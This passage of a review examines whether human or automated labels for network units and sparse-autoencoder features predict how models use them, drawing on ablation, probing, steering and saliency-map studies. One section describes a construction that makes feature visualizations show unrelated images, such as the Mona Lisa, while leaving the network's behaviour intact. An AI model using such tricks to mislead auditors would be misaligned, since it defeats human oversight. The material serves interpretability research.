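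Their best example is a unit in an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of places. The images that activate the unit most strongly show beds. When the team removed it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

Both results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes of equal size. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23 / 365, or about 0.06 points, so anyone who looks only at overall accuracy will miss it. Even if the network had misclassified every youth hostel, that would have lowered overall accuracy by at most 100 / 365, or 0.27 points. The test set had 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in total, so without the bed unit the network classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly.

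The bed unit was not unusual. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage, because some class is bound to do badly by chance. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions through the layer, using the same kind of random rotation as in Network Dissection, and again recorded the worst-hit class. Removing units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions did, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

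With this measure, removing a more selective unit did more harm to the worst-hit class, even though removing selective units still did less damage overall. Units that matched a visual concept also tended to matter more to their worst-hit class, but this relationship was weaker, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several classes.

The most relevant test for anyone who wants to rely on labels is whether a unit's concepts predict which class would lose the most accuracy without that unit. The team trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from each unit's match with about 1,200 visual concepts, using units from three copies of AlexNet. On units from two other copies, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. The concepts therefore carry information about what a unit does for the network. But the classifier was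 wrong for more than six units in ten, and it used all the concept scores, which is more information than a person reading one label would have.

### Removing units in groups

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this work to groups of units in VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, they used the training images to rank the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing each one did. They then removed the top units together and measured the result on different images, because testing on the images used to choose the units would exaggerate the effect.

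The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team measured accuracy on a balanced test in which the network had to tell ski resorts from everything else, so guessing would score 50%:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
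| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could recognize most ski resorts with only 20 of the 512 units, and without those 20 it did little better than guessing. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The team selected units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards, so the experiment shows that some units that matter for classifying ski resorts have sensible names, but not that a unit with a sensible name will usually matter. The labels also came from Network Dissection, with the objects outlined by another network rather than by people. But the team found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none, so recognizable units did contribute to classification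 in this network.

Removing the "snow" unit also doesn't show what the unit responds to. The network may need it to recognize ski resorts even if it detects any bright, smooth slope, including sand. Adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer, can make a unit's activity stop matching its label. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that mattered most for the original class and the false one.

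The response claim fails for the bed unit on the altered photograph, because the unit is active when no bed is present. But the use claim is consistent with the result, since higher activity in the bed unit went with the answer "bedroom". Someone who tested the label only on ordinary photographs would not discover that one claim can fail while the other holds.

The team also tested a network that generates pictures of churches. This time they chose units by their labels and then tested the effect, which is the order needed to test an expert's recognition of a unit. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. When the team forced 20 door units to be highly active at a chosen spot, a door usually appeared if the spot was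 on a building, especially if there was already a window there. Almost nothing happened if the spot was in the sky or on a tree.

"Door" is therefore a good description of what these units add to a picture, though their effect depends on what surrounds them. But the units belong to a generator and help produce the picture, so the experiment can't show what a classifier does with a door unit after detecting a door.

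### When several units do the same job

About half of the tree area remained after the team removed the 20 best tree units, so other units were evidently also producing trees. Because of this redundancy, removing one unit can have little effect even when the network uses that unit every time.

Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, each have an activity of 1 when a picture contains a bed and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "bedroom" whenever u₁ + u₂ is above 0.5. A picture of a bed gives a total of 2. Removing either unit leaves 1, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both leaves 0, and the network no longer recognizes any bedroom. Someone who removed the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

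Training with dropout can lead a network to develop such copies. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so a network does better if it does not rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become less reliant on a unit by copying its information to several others. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. The number of units that matched a concept also fell sharply, so the network had gone beyond copying information and had spread what it used to identify each class across many units that were harder to name.

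Redundancy also affects how to read the original result, because if selective units have more copies than other units, removing them one at a time will make them look less important than they are. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a later study confirmed that removing selective units one at a time does no special damage, but found that selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial when many units were removed together.

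A large effect is better evidence than a small one. The loss of 23 points on youth hostels shows that AlexNet was using the bed unit, or at least that it could not do as well without it. If the loss had been zero, the unit could have been useless or had a substitute.

### Networks trained to be less selective

Removing units from a trained network has another limitation. The rest of the network developed with those units present, so it may depend on them even if a different network could have worked without them. To address this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks that had fewer selective units from the start in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020).

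Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

Mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. The network trains normally when α is zero. A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, and a positive α rewards it.

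They tried this on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, training 20 networks for each setting. With α at −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. They could reduce selectivity to 0.12, about a third of its normal level, before accuracy fell back to its original level. Below about 0.10, accuracy got steadily worse. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

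Rewarding selectivity harmed the network at every strength tested. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest reward described cut accuracy to about 25%. More selective units might be easier to name, but forcing a network to have them made it much worse at classifying images.

These networks could have satisfied the new term without losing selectivity by spreading their response to a class, such as trucks, over a combination of units. The researchers therefore searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell, so in general the networks had not just moved selectivity from single units to combinations.

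The last two convolutional layers are an exception. In both networks the researchers examined this way, the highest selectivity they could recover from those layers stayed about the same however strongly they had discouraged selectivity. Object detectors in VGG-16 were also most common in the late layers. In these layers, a specialist looking only at single units might find little to recognize, while an SAE or another method that searches for directions could still find features that favor one class.

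The result nevertheless separates the claim that one trained network uses a particular unit from the claim that networks need units like it. Removing the unit is a reasonable way to test the first claim. The second covers every network that could do the task, so testing it requires training different networks. AlexNet can depend on its bed unit even if another network recognizes bedrooms just as well without one.

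For an expert's label, the first claim is usually the relevant one. If removing a cribriform unit changes a particular model's grades, it doesn't matter that a different model could have graded the slides without such a unit. The second claim matters when researchers argue that a unit must be important because good networks keep developing units like it. Leavitt and Morcos give a strong reason to doubt that argument, at least for class selectivity. But they did not test whether people could still recognize what the units in their less selective networks responded to, and a unit for fur or wheels could remain even if class selectivity fell considerably.

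*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. Networks may therefore need selective units early in training and depend on them less later. Removing units from a finished network could not reveal that early need.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Morcos and colleagues had also warned against interpreting a unit from its feature visualization, the synthetic image that activates it most. Supporters of the method hoped that these images would isolate what causes a unit to respond, whereas photographs mix the cause with whatever usually accompanies it. For example, a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always contains the rest of the dog's face.

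Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images and ordinary photographs help people predict a unit's activity. Participants saw images showing what made a unit of InceptionV1 most and least active, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

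People who knew how such networks work did no better than people who did not. Units hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This supports the response claim, since it suggests that people can learn something about ordinary units as well as hand-picked ones. But the team made the task as easy as possible by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. Success shows that people can tell a very strong response from a very weak one, but it is little evidence that they can judge the responses in between.

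In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people the harder task of judging which part of a photograph a unit responds to. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each photograph, covering a different area of each copy with a square. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

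People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Those shown synthetic images or photographs were right about 67% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers, who had designed the experiment and were familiar with such units, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants recruited online. Agreement between participants was modest, with kappa no higher than 0.40.

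People scored 92% at seeing which photographs belonged together but only 67% at identifying what in them made the unit respond. A pathologist could similarly match patches from a gallery reliably and still be wrong about what in them activates the feature. The squares had a fixed size and sometimes covered more than the relevant detail, so the 67% may understate what people knew. Both studies measured only the unit's activity, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the network's answer depended on the unit.

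### A unit that shows the Mona Lisa

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They began with two units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then built a new unit A, which works in effect like this:

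B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit, A, equals F and responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. A program that adjusts pixels to activate A will therefore draw a donut, even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

The team could do this to every unit in the last layer and even make the units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as a synthetic image. With a different trick, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network display nearly the same synthetic image without changing that network's accuracy.

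Nobody builds such a circuit by accident, so it mainly concerns auditors inspecting a network that someone else trained. To see whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, the team compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processed photographs and synthetic images of the same class. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of one. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for synthetic cats as to those for photographs of other things, such as airplanes or flowers. The similarity to synthetic cats rose only in the last third.

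Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs make a function largest and smallest is not enough to predict its other values. For almost any function a neural network can compute, another network can compute one with the same two extremes that behaves very differently between them. Without knowing more about the function, a person could not reliably predict even whether its value for a new input would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

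This proof rules out a guarantee, but synthetic images can still be useful in practice. The 82% in the easier experiment shows that people can usually learn something from them. The researchers recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas, and always looking at real images too. Real images don't fully solve the problem, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those as well.

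### Stop signs and braking

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) tests both what features respond to and what effect those same features have. It examines a driving model instead of a classifier. The model receives an image from a front-facing camera, the car's recent movements and an instruction to turn or go straight. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the best predicted score. The team trained an SAE with 384 features on the layer just before the model generates its paths.

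To find features that respond to road signs and people, the researchers edited photographs and kept the other inputs the same. An AI model proposed each edit, and an image generator carried it out. The edits included 193 changes of a traffic light from green to red, 46 added stop signs and 145 added pedestrians. In one example, turning the lights red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping completely. The tumor adipose feature lacked this kind of test.

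The team then raised the features that had responded most to these edits, one at a time, and measured how much harder the model planned to brake. If a feature becomes more active when a stop sign appears, and the model uses it accordingly, raising it should increase planned braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

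These figures are weak evidence that the model uses any particular feature, although many of the features are visually grounded and steerable, as Gagvani and colleagues say. Someone who knew only that a feature responds to pedestrians could predict the direction of its effect on braking slightly better than chance. This may be partly because the model represents a pedestrian with many features that cause braking only together. The edits were also imperfect. In one case the image generator added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so a feature might have responded to those changes instead.

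A feature's activity on unedited scenes did not reliably predict its effect either. For each of 270 features, the team compared how its activity normally varied with the model's output to how the output changed when they raised the feature. Across features, the correlation between the two was 0.69 for movement to the left or right, 0.43 for braking, and −0.29 for the curvature of the path. Features that normally accompanied sharper curves therefore tended, if anything, to straighten the path when raised.

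Feature 137 was the most reliable control for braking. Raising it increased braking in all 64 scenes in which the team tested it. It belongs to a group of 34 features that the team describes as representing fast, straight driving, because the 50 scenes that activated the group most showed cars going straight at high speed, with slightly less braking than average. A driving instructor who saw those scenes would probably expect raising feature 137 to make the car go faster, although the scenes illustrate the whole group and may not be typical of that feature. The model never controlled a car in these tests, so they measured only the paths it planned, not what would have happened after it began to brake.

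## Do recognized features drive what language models write?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so researchers can test directly whether it uses a feature. They change the feature and see whether the writing changes as the label suggests. A well-known early test changed a single unit in a model trained on shopping reviews.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then gave it IMDB film reviews labeled positive or negative and looked for units that helped a simple classifier tell the two apart. Sorting the reviews by whether a single unit was above or below a cutoff was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

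This is good evidence for the response claim, because the name rests on labeled reviews rather than an impression of a few top-activating examples. Radford and colleagues also tested the use claim by holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1 the reviews were enthusiastic ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 they were mostly complaints ("A waste of time and money"). Some of the complaints contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The difference in tone is easy to see, although the team showed a few random samples and did not count how many had the intended tone.

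Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the neuron instead. They used the same network, removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, and trained the classifier again. These are two of their four sets of reviews:

| Units the classifier could use | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
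| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

The classifier worked almost as well without the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most did better on the short reviews than the sentiment neuron alone. So Radford and colleagues were wrong to suggest that one neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

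The result is much weaker evidence about whether the network uses the sentiment neuron when it writes. A classifier retrained after the deletion can learn to use other units, and the classifier is not the part of the network that writes. The network could have relied on the neuron for its own predictions even if other units carried much of the same information. Switching the neuron off and letting the network write would have been a better test, but neither team reports doing this.

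Donnelly and Roegiest also found a reason to doubt the exact wording of the label. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short test review, the accuracy of a classifier using all the units fell to 52.17%, about chance. The network's state at the end of a review evidently depends heavily on the last few words. Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of a review as the network reads it, so "the tone of the latest words" may be a more accurate label than "whether the review is positive".

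### Grammar that the task doesn't need

Researchers use probes, the simple classifiers also used in the dead salmon experiments, to read sentiment and many other properties from networks. A probe can read the tense of a sentence from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use tense. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case where the network had no reason to use it.

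Researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A program, not a linguist, sorted the sentences. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% when the same type of network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

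Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the team took from a model trained on other text. When they started from random embeddings and trained on all the data, the probe's accuracy for this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The trained embeddings for "walked" and "walks" already differed, and the network preserved that difference.

A probe can be evidence that a network responds to a concept, but not that the network uses that response to produce its output. The same is true of a linguist's recognition of a past-tense feature in the network.

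### Removing the grammar

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words by removing that property from its activity and measuring how well it could still predict them. The labels came from text already annotated for grammar, so nobody had to interpret a set of examples.

To remove a property, they trained a probe to read it and deleted the directions that the probe relied on. If a probe uses a direction w of length 1, each list of activations h becomes

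h′ = h − (w·h)w

The new list has no component along w, since w·h′ = 0. But another probe may still read the property from other directions, so the team trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

BERT's final layer predicted about 94% of words correctly when nothing was removed. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

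| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removing it | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

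A probe could identify where phrases start and end much better than guessing (about 59%), but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing information about the broad part of speech lowered performance by 32 points. Across the six properties, how well a probe could identify a property was almost unrelated to how much removing it hurt performance, although six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

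The result for phrases also has limits, because Elazar and colleagues changed only the final layer, and they point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is closer to how BERT learned. BERT then predicted 57.7% of words. Removing the starts of phrases lowered this to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5% or 57.3%. So phrase boundaries may help BERT a little when it has to predict a word from context.

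The largest effects in the table are less reliable than they look. To remove grammatical relations, the team deleted 738 directions from a layer that has only 768 dimensions, which would damage almost any information in the layer. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated this part of the experiment and found that random removal did even more damage than targeted removal. By the original experiment's standard, this would mean there was no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

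Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods, which deleted only 41 directions, one for each kind of relation. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with one method and to 86.8% with the other, while deleting 41 random directions left it near 94%. So BERT did use grammatical relations, but removing them lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, not 87. The gentler methods also confirmed that BERT used parts of speech. They did not repeat the phrase-boundary tests because the data were unavailable.

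### Reading "primary" and writing "school"

A gallery of top-activating examples shows what activates an SAE feature, but not what the feature's decoder direction does to the output, because that effect depends on the layers that follow.

What activates a feature often differs from what it promotes, because a model has to keep track of words it has just read but rarely has to repeat them. After reading "primary", for example, it is more likely to write "school" than "primary" again. A feature can therefore respond very reliably to a word without making the model write that word.

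Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the response and the effect separately. They first multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. This gave a list of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if nothing happened in the layers between. They then calculated two scores:

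- input score = the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on its list
- output score = the rise in (1 − r/V) × p when the feature is raised

Here p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next word, r is that token's rank, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. To get the output score, the team gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and sharply increased the feature's activation. If a listed token rises from a probability near zero to first place with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

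One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had variants of "primary" at the top of its token list. Its input score was 0.822, so most of the tokens that activated it were on the list, but its output score was only 0.000005. When the team raised the feature moderately, the concept did not appear in the text. When they raised it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". So the label was accurate about the input, and the feature did affect the output at high values, but not by making the model write "primary".

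A feature in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern. Its list contained variants of "hair", its input score was 0 and its output score was 0.808. With the feature raised, the model continued a sentence about seeing someone by describing a girl's messy hair. None of the tokens that activated it most strongly were on its list, so someone who looked only at those tokens might never have suggested "hair".

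These roles tend to appear at different depths. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Features in between mostly scored low on both. A few features scored high on both, but even these often promoted a word that follows the one they respond to. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

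### Choosing features by their effects

If the output score measures something useful, features with high scores should be better for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.9, the steered texts contained about twice as many words from the features' lists. But this test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes words on its list.

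Their other test, which was more independent, used AxBench, a benchmark in which an AI model judges whether a steered text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The features came with concept labels. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gains were 86% and 21%. These gains came from dropping the concepts whose features had little effect rather than from making those features more effective. Asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers.

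Researchers can also include a feature's effect on the model's output in its label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write some labels from inputs that activated a feature and others from the words the feature promoted. One feature was active on sentences about business and competition and promoted words about war. Neither the inputs nor the promoted words describe the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

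The team tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, another AI model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, GPT-4o mini read a label and three sets of texts, one written with the labeled feature raised and two with other features raised, and had to choose the set that matched the label. Labels based on inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

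Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features:

- 41 pairs meant much the same thing.
- 23 pairs described different aspects of the feature that made sense together.
- In 23 pairs, the label based on outputs was a more general version of the other.
- 13 pairs had no clear relation.

The sample included only features for which both labels had passed the tests, so the share of unrelated pairs may be higher among ordinary features. In the 13 unrelated pairs, a description can be right about what activates a feature without describing what the feature does.

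Descriptions of effects also helped with features that have no top-activating examples for an expert to examine. Many SAE features are like this because they never activate on the texts that researchers have collected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the words that such features promoted, and these prompts activated 62% of one kind of feature and 9% of another.

### Political opinions in Claude

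Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested on a larger scale whether a feature's label predicts the effects of steering it. Researchers had earlier found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its activation, the model talked about the bridge. For the new study, they chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and measured how steering them changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. An automated method had labeled the features based on the texts that activated them.

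Several effects matched the features' labels. Moving the feature for anti-abortion views from its lowest to its highest setting increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same with the feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47%. The researchers kept these settings within a range where the model still answered general knowledge questions about as well as before.

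Other effects would have been hard to predict. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Raising a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the label might suggest that gender bias would fall. The label means only that the feature is active when a text discusses gender bias, so it doesn't indicate whether raising the feature will make the model more or less biased.

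Anthropic concludes that there is a mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and the behavior it produces. The evidence that recognized features drive what the model writes is mixed. The model's answers clearly depended on these features, often in the expected direction, but the labels did not describe all of the effects. The researchers also steered the model while it read the question, as well as while it answered, so some features may have changed how it understood the question.

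A feature's effect may also change with further training. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, which have had additional training for particular uses. Tests on a pretrained model may therefore be a poor guide to how a feature affects a fine-tuned one.

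### Features that people chose

AI models wrote most of the labels in the steering studies so far, but *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) includes features that human experts curated. It mainly tests AI agents, which must find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among about 131,000 features in a Gemma 2 model. Each concept also has a reference feature from Neuronpedia, a public catalog. Neuronpedia already offered some of these as settings for steering, and experts picked the others by comparing texts that did and did not express the concept.

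Given one text that expressed a concept and one that did not, the reference features were more active on the text that expressed it about 99% of the time. Raising them also increased the presence of the concept in the model's writing, which GPT-4o rated on a scale from 0 to 4. The increase was about 2.3 points more than under the better of two controls, which were no steering and steering in a random direction. An expert who chose features from the features' examples alone would probably achieve a smaller increase, because some of the reference features were already in use for steering.

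The best agents reached 94% of the experts' score on selectivity but only 54% on steering. A feature that separates texts well therefore cannot always change what the model writes.

For one concept, Portuguese, though, a careful test of what features respond to would have been a good guide to which ones would steer the model. The reference feature separated Portuguese texts from all the others, and raising it made the model introduce itself in Portuguese when asked in English. Another feature, which GPT-5.6 Sol chose, was equally selective and steered slightly better, even though it was much less active on Portuguese. Claude Opus 5 chose a feature that was more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation, and raising it did not change the language the model wrote in.

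A technique called SHIFT uses human judgment differently. Its developers started with a classifier that uses a language model's activity to predict a person's profession from a text. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, as it would if every nurse were a woman and every professor a man. Nothing in the data indicated which of the two the classifier should use, so it learned to use gender as a shortcut.

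The developers first identified the SAE features that most affected the classifier's answers. People then looked at what those features responded to and judged which were irrelevant to someone's profession, such as features for gendered words. After the developers removed the features judged irrelevant, the classifier relied less on gender.

This is one of the best results in favor of human recognition. An ablation can show that a feature affects the answer, but someone still has to decide whether it should. People could make that decision only because they could tell what the features responded to. If they had often been wrong about that, removing the features they chose would probably not have reduced the classifier's dependence on gender.

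The SHIFT experiment supports the claim that the model uses the chosen features as a group, though it doesn't support this for each label individually. People saw only features that already had an effect, so we can't infer from it how often a recognizable feature will matter. The experiment also changed a classifier's answers rather than text written by a language model.

### One feature with many effects

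Even a feature that a model clearly uses may not have one effect that a label could describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different prompts and compared what happened. For each prompt, they calculated

Δ = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

where the scores are the numbers the model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. If a feature always does the same thing, Δ should point in the same direction for every prompt, and the average cosine similarity between prompts should be close to 1.

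They studied two groups of features in Gemma 2, using three types of SAE. The features in one group seemed to help with an operation, such as copying. In one task, the prompt contained a string of random words followed by "enlarged", then repeated the string, and the model had to write "enlarged" again. A program chose the features in this group that were active in at least 90% of the prompts for a task, whatever the words were, and nobody labeled them by looking at examples.

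The model depended on these features. One task required it to learn which label went with which words. On questions it had originally answered correctly, removing nine of the features together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active lowered it to 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random features, though in one combination it fell only to 95.7%.

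Only 3 of the 239 selected features changed the scores in one consistent direction, and another 3 had effects confined to a few directions. Another 74 had widespread effects, and the remaining 159 fit none of the patterns the team had defined.

A useful feature could behave like this if, for example, it helps the model copy words. Removing it would lower the score for "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the score for "car" when the word is "car". If no other scores change, these two effects are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, although the feature does the same job both times.

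The second group contained features linked to facts about which country a city is in. An automated search had selected them for their role in changing the model's answer from one country to another. Their effects were more orderly, with 14% to 36% showing some simple structure, depending on the type of SAE. Even so, only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had one consistent direction. The study used at most 64 prompts per feature and covered one layer of one fairly small model, so other layers and models may differ.

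The output score measures whether a feature promotes words from a fixed list, but the word a copying feature promotes depends on the prompt. Such a feature could easily get a low output score while being essential to the task. To test a label such as "copies the word that came next last time", researchers would have to work out which word the feature should promote in each prompt, remove the feature, and check whether that word becomes less likely.

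## Do medical imaging models use the signs that clinicians recognize?

A doctor who checks a medical imaging model usually looks at a saliency map, rather than a feature's top-activating examples, and judges whether the parts it marks matter medically. Even if the map is accurate and those parts do matter, the model may not use the same signs as the doctor, because any part of an image contains more than one thing the model could use.

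### The right place for the wrong reason

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube into the chest, so many of a hospital's X-rays labeled as pneumothorax also show a tube. If a saliency map highlights an area containing both the edge of the collapsed lung and a tube, a radiologist might see the edge and approve of the map. But the map could look much the same if the model had responded only to the tube. Such a model would do well on the hospital's archive but miss patients who have not yet received a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

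Some cues aren't confined to one part of the image. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a pneumonia model that learned to recognize X-rays from an emergency room device. Pneumonia was much more common among patients X-rayed there, so the device's signature predicted the label. If such a signature affects the whole image, it affects the lungs too, so a map that marks the lungs can't rule out that the model used the signature.

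Researchers still often treat a sensible map as proof that a model uses the right features. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* shows maps for 15 test cases and concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations. It also concedes that the maps are too coarse to distinguish benign from malignant nodules. A map that marks a nodule therefore doesn't show which property of the nodule the model used, and whether the diagnosis is right depends on that property.

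*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* similarly describes its maps as confirming that the model "bases its predictions on clinically relevant features", although the maps barely match the lesions. The average intersection over union (IoU), the same ratio of shared area to total area that Network Dissection used, was 0.08. If a lesion lay entirely inside the colored region, that score would mean the region was 12.5 times as large as the lesion.

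### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

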